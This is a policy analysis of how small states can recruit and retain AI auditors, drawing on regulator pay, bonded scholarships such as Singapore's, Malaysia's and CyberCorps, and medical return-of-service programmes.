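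The EU's AI Office offers lower pay than the British institute but has legal powers that the institute lacks. Transformer reported that the office still recruited Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the institute, though at least two of its own staff moved to the institute in 2025. The office was also at a disadvantage because it can hire only EU citizens and its recruitment took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

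Small regulators can also be slow to hire. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), one of the country's 15 AI authorities, has 19 staff. In October 2025 it advertised for someone to set up a three-person division covering cybersecurity, the resilience of critical services and AI (CRR, *Cybersecurity, critical infrastructure & ai regulation principal inspector*). It was recruiting a senior inspector by July 2026, and on 5 November, more than a year after the first advert, it was advertising for both that post and the third one, according to *Hiring begins for cyber security, critical infrastructure and AI regulation inspectors* (Kitson 2026), an article sponsored by the regulator. The adverts do not state the pay, so low salaries may or may not be the reason. The senior inspector needs three years' experience in cybersecurity or similar regulatory work but none in AI. This makes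 the post easier to fill, but whoever takes it will have to learn to examine AI systems on the job.

Visas help the institute at the expense of countries that lose staff. An engineer from Jamaica or Trinidad can get a technical job and a visa from the British government, but her home government has no comparable prospect of hiring a British engineer. The EU also recruits from its small members. In a recruitment notice for the department that houses the AI Office, the European Commission (2026) especially encouraged applicants from 14 member states that are underrepresented among its staff, though it reserved no posts for them. Nine of the 14 have fewer than 10 million people, including Malta, Estonia, Luxembourg and Latvia.

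### Recruiting people and keeping them

Someone who accepts a modest salary for interesting work may still leave three years later. By then she has learned, at public expense, to test AI systems, so companies will pay her more than when she started, and she may have children and a mortgage. A good mission can therefore attract staff without retaining them. A large enough private offer also makes it worthwhile to buy out a bond that requires her to stay.

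Departures matter more in small teams. If each of two auditors has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, the regulator has a 19 percent chance of losing at least one. If a rival employer raises each auditor's chance of leaving to 25 percent, that figure rises to 44 percent, and the regulator spends much of its time training replacements. The institute has lost senior people too. Its careers page quotes praise for the work from Irving and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal, whom it describes as its former chief scientist and former research director. The page does not explain why they left those roles, and two people are too few to draw conclusions from.

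American fellowships that bring technologists into government for a year or two offer a larger sample. Sarah Schacht, then a researcher at the Beek Center for Social Impact + Innovation, traced 438 fellows from Code for America, Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps whose fellowships ran between 2011 and 2019. Of these, 76, or 17 percent, had continued in government work, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The rate was 20 percent for the Presidential Innovation Fellows and 16 percent for Code for America.

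Schacht's study counts fellows as "staying" if their second job after the fellowship was in government. This measures job changes instead of years, so it is not a retention rate. A fellow who spent six years in a government job and then moved to a company would count as a leaver. A fellow still in their first job after the fellowship would have no second job to count, and FedManager does not explain how Schacht classified such people. Her measure also seems to cover any government job, so a fellow who left the agency that trained them could count as staying.

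Schacht relied on LinkedIn, published CVs and fellows' own reports, because the American government does not track fellows. She could not find a surprising number of them online within a year of their finishing. If 40 were missing and she counted them all as leavers, the true share who stayed could be as high as 26 percent. Even then, most fellows would have left. But they had signed up for a temporary post, so the study is a poor guide to how long permanent auditors stay.

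FedManager lists four explanations for why fellows leave, and none is low pay. Programmes advertise the fellowship as a "tour of duty", so people may treat it as a career break. Fellows who want to stay often start looking for a government job too late, and should begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. Some may use code developed in the programme to start their own companies, and others find the work exhausting. About a fifth became suppliers to the government within two years, which suggests that some left for money but kept working on public projects. A small state could address the late job searches at almost no cost by offering good fellows a permanent post halfway through.

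### The remedies and their costs

An allowance is the easiest remedy to introduce because it doesn't change the ordinary pay scale. Paying five auditors an extra €30,000 each would cost €150,000 a year before employer taxes, or 0.15 percent of the €100 million that Malta pledged for AI and digital technology in its 2026 budget. A senior specialist on €50,000 would then earn €80,000. That is still less than the roughly €97,000 the British institute pays at the bottom of Level 4, but it would make a move to London much less tempting. Malta already has allowances, but its market corrector adds at most about €5,000 to a €50,000 salary, while the British allowance adds at least 70 percent to base pay at Level 5.

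The main drawback of an allowance is resentment. A bank examiner may work beside an AI auditor on the same grade who takes home €30,000 more. Allowances also lose their value unless they are raised regularly, as Jarnecki and Buckley found with the British supplements for digital staff. Departments had to fund those supplements from their own budgets, which discouraged them from joining the scheme. Jarnecki and Buckley proposed a central fund, with a limit on posts so that departments would not relabel ordinary jobs as technical. They also suggested letting staff exchange part of their employer's pension contribution for salary. That costs the state little, but staff who choose it will have smaller pensions.

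Taking technical jobs off the normal pay scale goes further. The British institute's posts are outside the civil service's digital pay framework, and Singapore compares its government technology salaries with those at leading private firms, according to Jarnecki and Buckley. Singapore is the most relevant example for a small state, though few small states are as rich. If private pay rises 20 percent in two years, so does the bill for a government that matches it, and a finance minister may stop matching it just when staff are hardest to keep. The exemption can also do harm if it covers only one institution. If Ireland's AI Office paid double what the railway regulator pays, it might recruit that regulator's only AI inspector, and Ireland would have spent more without gaining an inspector. Paying the higher rate for the same kind of work at every regulator would avoid that.

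Senior staff already commonly move between regulators. Paul Byrne, for example, ran the Medical Council's work on education, innovation and AI before joining Ireland's AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland's AI Office appointed* (2026). People like Byrne don't have to take the pay cut that a company employee would, but each move leaves a vacancy in another public body.

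Secondments, in which an employee works elsewhere for a time and then returns, let a regulator borrow people it could not afford to hire. A bank or university might lend a specialist for a year and share the salary, so the regulator pays perhaps half the cost. But someone on loan from a bank cannot audit that bank or its competitors, so in a country with three banks they would have little banking work to do. A regulator can also send its own auditor to Brussels or London to learn. It would probably keep paying her salary, and a team of two would be down to one person while she was away. She might also be offered a permanent job there.

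Fixed-term posts let a government pay more without committing to employ someone for a whole career. In 2026 Ireland's energy regulator offered €88,952 to €116,142 for a technical inspector on a four-year contract with a view to a permanent appointment, according to CRU's *Senior Technical Inspector*. The job is in gas safety, but the terms would suit an AI auditor. The EU's AI Office expects to fill about 40 posts in 2027, including posts for lawyers and paralegals, on one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

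A six-year limit forces out people who want to stay. Shorter terms also leave posts empty more often. If a regulator has five auditors on four-year contracts and takes six months to replace each one, an average of about 11 percent of its posts, or more than half a post, will be vacant. New auditors then need months to learn the work. A contract that becomes permanent after a successful first term, as contracts at the Irish energy regulator may, avoids most of this turnover, but the government then has to keep paying the higher salary or risk losing the auditor.

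## What bonded scholarships show

A bond makes leaving more expensive but does not close the pay gap. Singapore, Malaysia and the United States have run bonded scholarships for many years. Only Singapore is a small state, and none of the three has published results for AI auditors, but their experience helps show when people leave early and what happens when the state cannot provide the promised job.

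### How the contract works

The state usually pays tuition fees and a living allowance. Some contracts fix the period of service in advance, while others tie it to the length of the degree. CyberCorps, an American programme that has trained cybersecurity specialists for government since 2001, uses the second approach. It pays for up to three years of study, according to *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a review by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each graduate then works in a qualifying job for as long as the scholarship lasted, with a minimum of one year.

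A scholar who leaves early has to repay some or all of the money. Singapore's government scholarships use roughly pro-rata repayment, in which the debt shrinks with each year she serves. In the United States, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the statute, a CyberCorps graduate who leaves before completing one year of service owes the full amount, and the debt falls in proportion only after that year. If she doesn't pay, the debt becomes a federal student loan with interest from the date of the award.

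It is hard to collect a debt from someone who has moved abroad, so some contracts add sureties, people who promise to pay if the scholar does not. *Non-Fulfilment of Bond Obligations*, the rules of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, makes scholars and their sureties "jointly and severally liable", so the university can demand the whole sum from any one of them. The debt grows at 10 percent compound interest a year. If an engineer takes a job in London without permission, the university can pursue her parents if they signed as sureties. Starting a postgraduate degree without approval or ignoring the university's reminders is also a breach.

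The university asks for six years of work in "a Singapore entity", a category much broader than the public service. A bond like that keeps graduates in the country but doesn't necessarily bring any of them to a regulator.

### When leaving pays

Suppose a government pays €200,000 for a degree and the graduate owes four years of service. Each year she serves takes €50,000 off the debt, so after one year she owes €150,000. If a company then offers her €60,000 a year more than the ministry pays, she gains €180,000 over the three remaining years, enough to pay off the debt and keep €30,000. If the offer is only €40,000 higher, she gains €120,000 and is €30,000 short. Only those three years count, because once the bond ended she could take the better job without repaying anything, provided it was still available.

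The break-even raise is €50,000 a year, which is the cost of the scholarship divided by the years owed. It is the same after three years of service as after one, because the debt and the remaining years shrink together. Other contracts give different results:

| Scholarship | Years owed | Raise at which leaving breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 4 | €50,000 |
| €100,000 | 4 | €25,000 |
| €100,000 | 2 | €50,000 |
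| €200,000, after one year served and five years of interest at 10 percent | 4 | About €80,500 |

A bond on a cheap degree is weak because the graduate has little to repay if she leaves. A master's degree for an AI auditor might cost about €100,000, and a senior specialist in Malta could earn roughly €47,000 more a year at the British AI Security Institute. Over four years the extra pay would exceed the cost of the degree, so a four-year bond would not make her stay. A two-year bond would just about be enough, but she would then be free to leave. To make a longer bond work, the government would have to charge more than the degree cost, through interest or a penalty.

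CyberCorps has a stronger bond than most of these examples. By early 2022 it had spent about $621 million on 4,707 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each. A recipient who left with two years of service still owed and repaid that sum would need a raise of about $66,000 a year over those two years to break even. The National Science Foundation, which runs the programme with the government's personnel office, reported in its *2023 Biennial Report* (2024) that recent graduates earned about $81,000 on average.

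Tax makes it even harder to leave, because a scholar usually repays the bond out of taxed income. At a 40 percent tax rate, a €60,000 raise leaves €36,000 a year, or €108,000 over three years, which is less than the €150,000 she owes. To cover the debt in that time, she would need a raise of about €83,000 before tax. She would also have to pay the €150,000 at once or borrow it.

But if the new employer pays the debt, the scholar gains from any raise. For a company that gives its top engineers packages of $1 million, €150,000 is about two months' pay for one engineer. The ministry recovers the money but loses the auditor, and a new student funded with that money will need several years to finish a degree and learn the work.

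### Singapore

Few of Singapore's government scholarship recipients leave early. Chan (2025) told parliament in *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* that ministries and public agencies awarded 4,500 scholarships between 2014 and 2023, or 450 a year. In an average year, 10 recipients broke their bonds while still studying and 14 resigned before serving their full time.

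Dividing these 24 people by the 450 gives 5.3 percent, but that is the true breaking rate only if the number of awards stayed level. The 450 have just won their scholarships, while the 24 won theirs at various times over perhaps the previous nine years, since a scholar studies for about four years before starting to serve. If the earlier groups averaged 300 students, the rate would be 8 percent.

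Another method is to divide the 24 by everyone under bond at the time. With four years of study and an assumed five of service, that is about 4,000 people, so 0.6 percent left each year. That yearly risk adds up to about the same 5 percent over nine years. Calculating a proper rate would require following one year's scholars until every one of them had either finished serving or left. Chan did not give that figure, but it is probably below one in ten.

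An earlier parliamentary answer, *STEM scholarships statistics* (Teo, 2016), follows a fixed group, but not for long enough to show how many eventually broke their bonds. Three public bodies sent 511 students abroad between 2007 and 2012 to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. By March 2016, 24 of them (4.7 percent) had left before completing their bonds, and the other 487 were "still studying or working in the various agencies". The 2012 students were just finishing four-year degrees by then, and the 2007 students had worked for about five years at most. Many of the 487 still had time to break their bonds, so the final share was probably higher.

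Singapore's Ministry of Education (2022) reported in *Bond fulfilment of tuition grant holders & scholars* that about 4 percent of the foreign students Singapore subsidised defaulted over a decade. The other 96 percent again includes people who had not yet finished. If their bonds accept any Singapore employer, as the university's does, many of them may have served the whole period at private companies.

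Singapore's low figures may be due as much to the jobs as to the contracts. It chooses its scholars carefully and offers them good careers. The Public Service Commission's *Annual Report 2025* describes its scholarships as a route to leadership in the public service. The commission awarded only 61 that year, 17 of them to students of engineering or information technology, and 53 of the recipients went abroad to study. Scholars on its general track can move between agencies after they graduate. A small state that copied the contracts but lacked Singapore's career prospects or competitive technology salaries should expect more of its scholars to leave.

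### Malaysia

Malaysia, with more than 30 million people, is not a small state, but like many small states it loses graduates to richer countries. Since 2010 its Public Service Department has sent 16,967 students abroad on scholarships, and 2,848 of them, about one in six, have repaid the money to work overseas. RinggitPlus' *2,848 Scholarship Holders Pay Government RM770 Million to Exit Bond* reports a total of 770 million ringgit, an average of about 270,000 each, and says the most expensive courses cost up to 1.2 million. Popular destinations include Australia, Britain, the United States, and two small states, Singapore and Brunei, that pay well enough to attract other countries' scholars.

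The share will rise if any of the more recent students buy themselves out. It also understates how many scholars the government went without, because only about 49 percent of recipients had joined the public sector. Others worked for government-linked or private companies, or were still studying. A scholar at a private company in Kuala Lumpur may help the economy but cannot do audits for a regulator.

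In 2023 the government began to let scholars delay their return by up to three years, after which they must come home or repay everything. Three years at a testing institute in London could be good training for an AI auditor, but it would have the same drawbacks for a small team as a secondment. Malaysia now sends far fewer students abroad. In 2020 it sponsored 19,908 students, and only 464 of them went abroad. A country without a suitable degree of its own cannot do the same.

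Some scholars neither serve their bond nor repay the money. By October 2025, Malaysia's Public Service Department had referred about 550 defaulters, owing 81.2 million ringgit, to the government's lawyers, and only 17.5 million of that had been recovered, according to Free Malaysia Today's *549 cases of JPA loan defaulters referred to AGC*. The department's unpaid scholarship debts and penalties totalled 341.5 million ringgit in 2024. It now plans to refuse scholarships to defaulters' close relatives until the debt is paid. This puts pressure on the family, much as sureties do in Singapore, except that the relatives never agreed to guarantee the debt. Small states have fewer lawyers to pursue debts in foreign courts, so they would probably recover less unless they asked for sureties at the start.

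Critics in Malaysia think the bonds address the wrong problem. In The Sun's *M'sia losing talent to career stagnation, not higher pay*, the economist Geoffrey Williams blames the loss of talent on a lack of skilled jobs and slow promotion, with older people holding on to senior posts. He argues that higher salaries abroad come with higher living costs, calls the bonds "indentured programmes" and would abolish them. He also points out that buy-outs free up money for new scholars. Teh Choon Jin, who represents private colleges, would keep the bonds but thinks scholars also need meaningful jobs and mentors to return to.

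Neither cites a survey of the people who left, so their explanation is a plausible opinion. If they are right, small regulators are at a disadvantage, because a team of three auditors has perhaps one senior post, and whoever holds it may stay for 20 years. The freed money Williams describes also helps less than it seems to, because a small regulator is usually shorter of trained people than of scholarship money.

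### When the state cannot provide the job

Until 2025, CyberCorps looked like a success. By October 2023 it had produced 4,512 graduates, and NSF reported that 94 percent had been placed, across more than 140 government bodies. Of those who found jobs, 83 percent did so within six months of graduating. But graduates have to find their own government jobs, usually within 18 months. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a debt, even if no agency is hiring.

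In 2025 many agencies stopped hiring as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. From February, NASA, the health department and others cancelled students' job offers, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. The programme's organisers cancelled its annual job fair in Washington, and an official email advised students to "get creative" in their search. Jobs with government contractors did not count towards the government service their scholarships required. One student who already owed more than $100,000 faced another $150,000 of debt. Some considered taking private jobs to repay the money, although the scheme was meant to bring them into government.

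Students suggested to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the government either waive repayment for graduates who cannot find a qualifying post or guarantee a job with each scholarship. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* also quotes Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide, who said of the students' confidence in the programme, "I don't know how you get that trust back". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that in November 2025 the personnel office promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time and said it had not yet moved anyone into repayment. By then, students had spent most of a year expecting to have to repay.

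In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a natural employer for these graduates, promised 100 summer internships. It cancelled them in the spring because Congress had not funded its parent department, and an official apologised to students for the "run-around" they had faced two years in a row, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Agencies can use internships to process security clearances before students graduate, so a cancelled internship can also delay the job that would have followed.

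In April 2026 the personnel office said it was confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). On 2 June its director wrote to every federal agency, urging them to hire from lists of approved candidates, and the CyberCorps list still had 549 names (Kupor (2026), *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). Some of these people may have just graduated, so this is not proof that the office failed to place the earlier group, but the backlog had clearly not gone away. By September, CISA was rebuilding its workforce and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It is unclear how many of them were CyberCorps graduates.

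Clearance delays are an old problem. In January 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that scholars begin the security clearance process before they graduate, because otherwise they "could easily turn to the private sector". An AI auditor at a Caribbean bank regulator would probably need less vetting than an American cyber specialist, but she could also take a private-sector job if hiring were slow.

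A small state is more exposed to this kind of failure than the United States. An American graduate whose agency stops hiring can apply to others, including state and local governments. In a country of 300,000 people, the regulator that sponsored the scholar may be the only public body with a job for her. If a new finance minister freezes recruitment in the year she returns, she could have nowhere to serve. Her experience could also quickly deter later applicants, because most of them would know her in a country where only a few dozen people a year graduate in computing. The state could avoid this by creating the post in the budget when it awards the scholarship, and by cancelling the debt if it does not offer her a suitable job within, say, six months of graduation.

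### After the bond ends

Governments publish much less about whether scholars stay once they are free to leave. None of the three Singaporean answers to parliament includes a retention rate, and Malaysia's 49 percent counts everyone who joined the public sector, including any who have since left. NSF's 94 percent is the share of graduates who found a qualifying job, which is neither a completion rate nor a retention rate.

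CyberCorps has come closest to measuring retention. In 2023 its evaluators surveyed graduates who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier. Of those who answered, 31.3 percent were still in their first job after graduation, and another 49 percent had left that job after two or three years. Scholarships last up to three years, so many of them would have finished their required service at about that time, which is consistent with the bond having kept them in the job. But the survey asked about the first job, so a graduate who moved from the navy to the energy department is counted as having left. Among those who answered, the share still in government must therefore be higher than 31.3 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

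Low response rates weaken the result further. Between 2014 and 2019, only 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered these surveys, and GAO concluded that the answers were not enough to calculate how long people stay in government. If 40 percent answered in 2023, the true share still in their first job could be from about 13 to 73 percent, depending on how many of the others were still in theirs. American law requires the agencies to report how long graduates stay in their first jobs, but it does not penalise people who ignore the survey after finishing their service. The agencies had not used government-wide hiring data to fill the gap because of the data's limitations.

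A small team's hiring needs depend heavily on how long scholars stay after their bonds end. If every auditor leaves as soon as a four-year bond ends, a regulator with five auditors has to hire five new graduates every four years, indefinitely. If most stay for ten years, it needs only half as many or fewer. A small state could measure this better than the United States has, since one official could telephone 20 former scholars once a year.

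### Bonds for AI specialists

There seems to be no bonded scholarship for people who will audit or regulate AI. The closest is the new form of CyberCorps. In May 2026 its administrators emailed universities to say that students enrolling now would be unemployable in two to three years "without significant AI background", and renamed the programme CyberAI. CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* describes the dismay of existing scholars, whom the email called "legacy" students. One said that almost all of their universities had been discouraging the use of AI.

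On 28 July NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities. According to NSF's *FAQ*, each university chooses whether to train cybersecurity specialists to use AI or AI specialists to protect AI systems from attack. Students receive tuition and $27,000 or $37,000 a year to live on. In return, according to Stanford's summary of the terms, they must do AI or cybersecurity work for a government organisation for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They have to find these jobs themselves.

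An AI auditor would need some of these skills. Someone who has learned to protect AI systems could check whether an attacker can trick a hospital's chatbot into releasing patient records, but would need other training to find out whether a lending tool treats two groups of applicants differently. Master's students who start in 2026 will mostly graduate in 2028 and finish their service around 2030, so no one can measure the scheme's five-year retention rate until about 2035.

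Other governments may try something similar. Malaysia will concentrate future scholarships on seven fields, including AI and cybersecurity, though its AI field is "AI and Digital Transformation", which need not include oversight. A four-year degree followed by a four-year bond commits a regulator to a choice of subject for eight years, and that choice can quickly become outdated. The American CyberCorps programme decided within a single spring that its syllabus was out of date. A one-year master's degree for someone already in the public service would reduce that risk and cost less, but the lower cost would also make the bond easier to buy out.

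## What medical return-of-service programmes show

Since the 1930s, some health programmes have paid people to work where doctors are scarce, and researchers have followed some of the doctors for decades after their obligations ended. Medicine therefore has evidence on whether people complete their service and stay afterwards, which is mostly lacking for engineering scholarships.

### How many serve

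Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, reviewed 43 studies of return-of-service programmes, most of which recruited doctors. Thirty-four of the studies covered American programmes, and only one came from a developing country, South Africa. All 43 were observational, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to programmes at random.

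For 25 programmes, the studies gave enough detail to calculate the share of participants who went on to serve. The pooled estimate was 71 percent (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 80 percent), and individual programmes ranged from 33 to 100 percent. These figures include everyone who had finished their service or was still doing it at the time of the study, so a doctor one month into a four-year contract counts the same as one who served all four years. The completion rate was therefore probably lower.

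The pooled share was 84 percent in programmes that banned buy-outs and 67 percent in programmes that allowed them, but only four programmes banned them and the difference was not statistically significant.

The age at which people sign seems to matter more. American state programmes that recruited students had lower completion rates than those that recruited trained doctors, for example by paying off their loans. Bärnighausen and Bloom attribute this to changing preferences, since a student who likes the idea of family medicine at 19 may want to be a heart surgeon by 26. In a study of these programmes cited in *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* (Verma, Ford and colleagues, 2016), 66.5 percent of scholarship holders completed their service and 27.2 percent bought themselves out. Where the contract treated service and repayment as equally acceptable,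 only 44.7 percent completed their service.

New Zealand, one of the few small states in this literature, tried a scheme with no penalty for leaving. Doctors training as general practitioners could receive $10,000 a year after tax for up to five years if they worked in communities that struggled to recruit, with payments starting after the third year. Of the 115 who joined in 2009, 102 had opted out by 2012. The government lost little money because it had not yet paid them, but it gained few doctors.

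### Who signs up

Bärnighausen and Bloom also compared participants with other health workers. Participants were less likely to stay at the same site or in the same area in six of seven comparisons, but more likely to work in some underserved area in 11 of 13. Both can be true because a doctor may leave the village a programme assigned her to and move to a clinic in a poor part of a city.

The first count may be one too high. It appears to include the study of American state programmes among those that found lower retention, but Verma and colleagues report that this study found higher retention. After four years, 71 percent of the doctors with an obligation were still in their original practice, compared with 61 percent of the others. After eight years, the figures were 55 and 52 percent. The contracts themselves may explain some of the early gap.

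The second count favours bonds, but this may be because of who joined. Suppose 20 of 100 medical students already want to work in rural areas. All 20 take a rural bursary, and so do ten others, who serve their time and then move to the city. Years later, 20 of the 30 participants work in rural areas and none of the 70 non-participants do. The bursary would look very effective, although it had not changed where anyone ended up. Most of the studies that adjusted for differences between the groups used factors such as age, sex and specialty. A few also included whether people had wanted rural work before they joined. None could rule out that participants would have made the same choices without the money.

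The comparisons also leave out people who took the money and never served, which makes the programmes look better than they were. Bärnighausen and Bloom conclude that the programmes placed many health workers, but that the evidence does not show the programmes increased the supply.

### Southern Africa

Results from poorer countries are much worse. For *Effectiveness of return-of-service schemes for human resources for health retention* (2023), Mabunda, Durbach and colleagues tried to follow everyone whose health studies were funded between 2000 and 2010 by the governments of South Africa and three small states, Botswana, Eswatini and Lesotho. They obtained 5,616 names, but only two South African provinces, Mpumalanga and Northern Cape, had complete service records. After they removed students who had died or failed, among others, 1,056 people remained. None of the small states could provide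 the data needed to calculate a completion rate.

By March 2023, 704 of the 1,056 had defaulted, including 275 who had never served a day. The other 352 had finished or were still serving, and their 33 percent share is the figure to compare with the pooled 71 percent. Only 257, or 24.3 percent, had met their whole obligation.

The study also reports that 229 people were "retained" beyond their obligation and that 213 were still serving. The 229 are among the 257 who finished their obligation, since people have to finish it before serving beyond it. Of the 213, 95 were still working off their obligation. The other 118 had finished and were still in the service, which is 46 percent of those who finished and 11 percent of everyone funded. Roughly half of the "retained" group had therefore stayed for a while and then left.

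The paper misinterprets another of its figures. South African medical and pharmacy graduates do an internship, which can be in any province, before their owed service begins. Of those who interned outside the province that had funded them, 73.5 percent defaulted, compared with 57.0 percent of those who stayed. One divided by the difference between these rates is about six, and the paper says this means governments had to fund six people who interned elsewhere to have one complete the contract. The calculation actually shows one extra default for every six internships taken outside the province. About one in four of those who interned elsewhere had not defaulted. The internship may not have caused even the extra defaults, because people who already planned to leave had more reason to intern elsewhere.

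Provincial payroll records did not show whether doctors had moved to another province, so some defaulters may have been working in public hospitals elsewhere in South Africa. The country probably lost fewer doctors than the provincial figures suggest. Two provinces are also a poor sample, and the Eastern Cape's 28 percent default rate covers only medical students trained in Cuba.

Mabunda, Durbach and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Investing in health workers* that the two provinces had spent about $70 million on 1,115 people, and that almost 48 percent of the money paid for service the provinces never received. That share appears to include 58 students who failed or died, so not all of it was due to defaults. Neither province had any record of recovering money from defaulters.

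Medical students whom the provinces sent to Cuba cost about $260,000 each, five times as much as those trained at home, but defaulted less often (38 percent against 70). Their larger debt could explain the difference, but only if graduates expect someone to collect it. Half of the Cuban-trained doctors were also still working off their obligation and could still leave.

The cost study has partial figures for Eswatini, which has about 1.2 million people and sent all 110 of its students abroad, 95 of them to South Africa. Sixty-three defaulted, two of them because they could not find work, and the government did not know where most of the other 61 were. Eswatini's terms were unusually weak because graduates who served still had to repay half the money, so serving saved the average student only about $16,000. *Identifying the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) of return-of-service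 bursary schemes* reports seventeen weaknesses and one strength, based on interviews with officials who run the schemes in Eswatini, Botswana and Lesotho. The weaknesses included outdated policies and agreements with other countries that nobody had renewed.

Default rates in the region are not always this high. A privately run South African scheme that places graduates in public hospitals lost only 10 of 83 people between 1999 and 2013.

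### Japan's nine-year contract

The most successful large programme is Japan's Jichi Medical University, which the national government and the country's 47 prefectures founded in 1972 to train rural doctors. It admits two or three students a year from each prefecture, charges them no tuition, and requires them to work in their home prefecture for nine years, including about five in rural areas.

*A Contract-based System for Physician Practice in Their Home Region in Japan* (Watanabe, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,534 graduates. During their obligation, 97.2 percent worked in their home prefecture, though about 1,000 of them had not yet finished the nine years. Among those past the nine-year mark, up to 44 years after graduating, 71.0 percent were working there in 2021. But only 12.1 percent of this group worked in areas the government classes as short of doctors, compared with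 24.8 percent of those still under obligation. The scheme keeps doctors in the prefecture much better than in the areas that need them most. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have gone home anyway.

Other Japanese bonds help to separate the contract from the people who sign it. Matsumoto, Matsuyama and colleagues (2021), in *Education policies to increase rural physicians in Japan*, measured how many graduates were still honouring their contracts five years after graduation:

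| Programme | Still honouring the contract after five years | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Jichi Medical University | 98% | About $219,000 |
| Medical school place reserved for local students, with scholarship | 90% | About $123,000 on average |
| Scholarship alone | 81% | About $123,000 on average |

The last two groups usually receive the same amount and owe the same length of service, so the price of leaving does not explain the gap between them. Students with reserved places come from the prefecture, go through a separate admission process and usually take extra courses in rural medicine. Some of the difference probably comes from choosing people with local ties and some from the training, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

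The nine-year obligation also deters people. *Negative Aspects of the Regional Quota System in Japan* (Yamamoto, Ozaki et al., 2019) reports that a considerable number of students and young doctors repay their loans, partly because the obligation is so long, and that some medical schools cannot fill their reserved places.

Whether doctors stay after their contract ends also depends on where they work. *Post-obligation physician retention among Jichi Medical University graduates in Okinawa prefecture, Japan* (Oyama, Kawazuma and colleagues, 2026) compares eight prefectures in and around the southern island of Kyushu that all use the Jichi contract. At least ten years after graduation, 84.2 percent of Okinawa's doctors were still in the prefecture, compared with 44.2 percent of Saga's. The contract cannot explain this 40-point gap, because both prefectures use it. Okinawa is a chain of islands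 with about 1.5 million people, which makes it one of the better stand-ins for a small state. Larger hospitals there supervise doctors on remote islands and visit them every quarter, and a relief programme supplies about 200 days of cover a year. Oyama and colleagues also point to a strong regional identity, but they did not test any of these explanations.

### After the obligation ends

North American results are mixed. The National Health Service Corps, an American government programme, pays for training or clears debts in return for work in underserved areas. Its 2012 brief, *NHSC Clinician Retention*, reports that 82 percent of those who had completed their service were still in an underserved area up to a year later, and 55 percent after ten years. An older study of its rural doctors, summarised by Verma and colleagues, found that 29 percent remained after eight years, compared with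 52 percent of rural doctors who had joined no programme. The brief counts a move from one underserved area to another as staying, which partly explains its higher figure.

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province of about half a million people, did better. Among doctors who started practising there between 2000 and 2005, 19 percent of those with a return-of-service agreement had left the province by the end of the study, compared with 42 percent of the others. According to *To stay or leave*, a 2025 review, fewer doctors completed their service under agreements that gave them little choice about whether to sign or where to work.

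*General practice workforce retention strategies* (Jefferson, Golder and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier reviews, describes the Newfoundland result as covering the repayment period. If so, the contracts may explain much of it. All three comparison-group studies of return-of-service programmes for family doctors were positive, but both studies of nurses were negative. Jefferson and colleagues rated their confidence in all five reviews they included as "critically low". They found no evidence on compulsory service, in which every graduate has to serve. This gap is unfortunate because compulsory service removes the problem of who volunteers.

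The table shows how far completion and retention can diverge.

| Programme | Finished or still serving | Still there after the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate, 25 programmes | 71% | 12% to 90%, measured in incompatible ways |
| Two South African provinces | 33% | 11% of everyone funded |
| Eswatini | 43% | No data |
| Jichi Medical University | 97% | 71% in the home prefecture, 12% in underserved areas |
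| National Health Service Corps | Not reported in the 2012 brief | 55% of those who finished, after ten years |

The last row makes the programme look more successful than it was, because it leaves out people who never finished. If 71 percent had finished, in line with the pooled estimate, 55 percent of those who finished would be 39 percent of everyone funded.

### Whether AI auditors would behave like doctors

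Most of the differences between the two jobs make an AI auditor harder to keep than a doctor. A small state would be optimistic to expect 71 percent of its bonded auditors to serve, unless it could offer careers as good as those that keep Singapore's scholars in public service.

Governments control who may practise medicine, and some use that control to obtain service. In Canada, many foreign-trained doctors can qualify only through a hospital residency. Only 410 of 1,356 applicants got one in 2021, according to *At the mercy of some of the regulations*, and most of the positions open to them require a period of service. An AI auditor can leave a regulator for a bank without anyone's permission. A government could license auditors, but the licence would matter only for official audits, and auditors could earn more by building AI systems instead. Licensing is also not enough to enforce a bond.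 South African doctors need a licence too, and most of the bonded doctors in the two provinces defaulted.

Which medical finding applies depends on how many public bodies employ AI auditors. A doctor who leaves one rural clinic can move to another, and the government that paid for her training still benefits. Where only one regulator examines AI systems, an auditor who leaves it has left the service, so the relevant finding is the discouraging one, that participants are less likely to stay at the same site. Ireland has 15 authorities to staff, so its auditors are in a position more like the doctors', and one who moves from the railway regulator to the central bank is still doing public work.

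Ties to a place should help regulators more than they help rural clinics. Medical programmes have to send people to villages where many would rather not live, whereas a regulator is usually in the capital, near the graduate's friends and the better schools. Japan's experience suggests that choosing people with roots in the country would help too. But auditors can work remotely, which most doctors can't, so an engineer who wants to stay in Suva can work for a company in Sydney instead of the regulator. The regulator would then still have a post to fill, though the country would keep her taxes and perhaps her advice.

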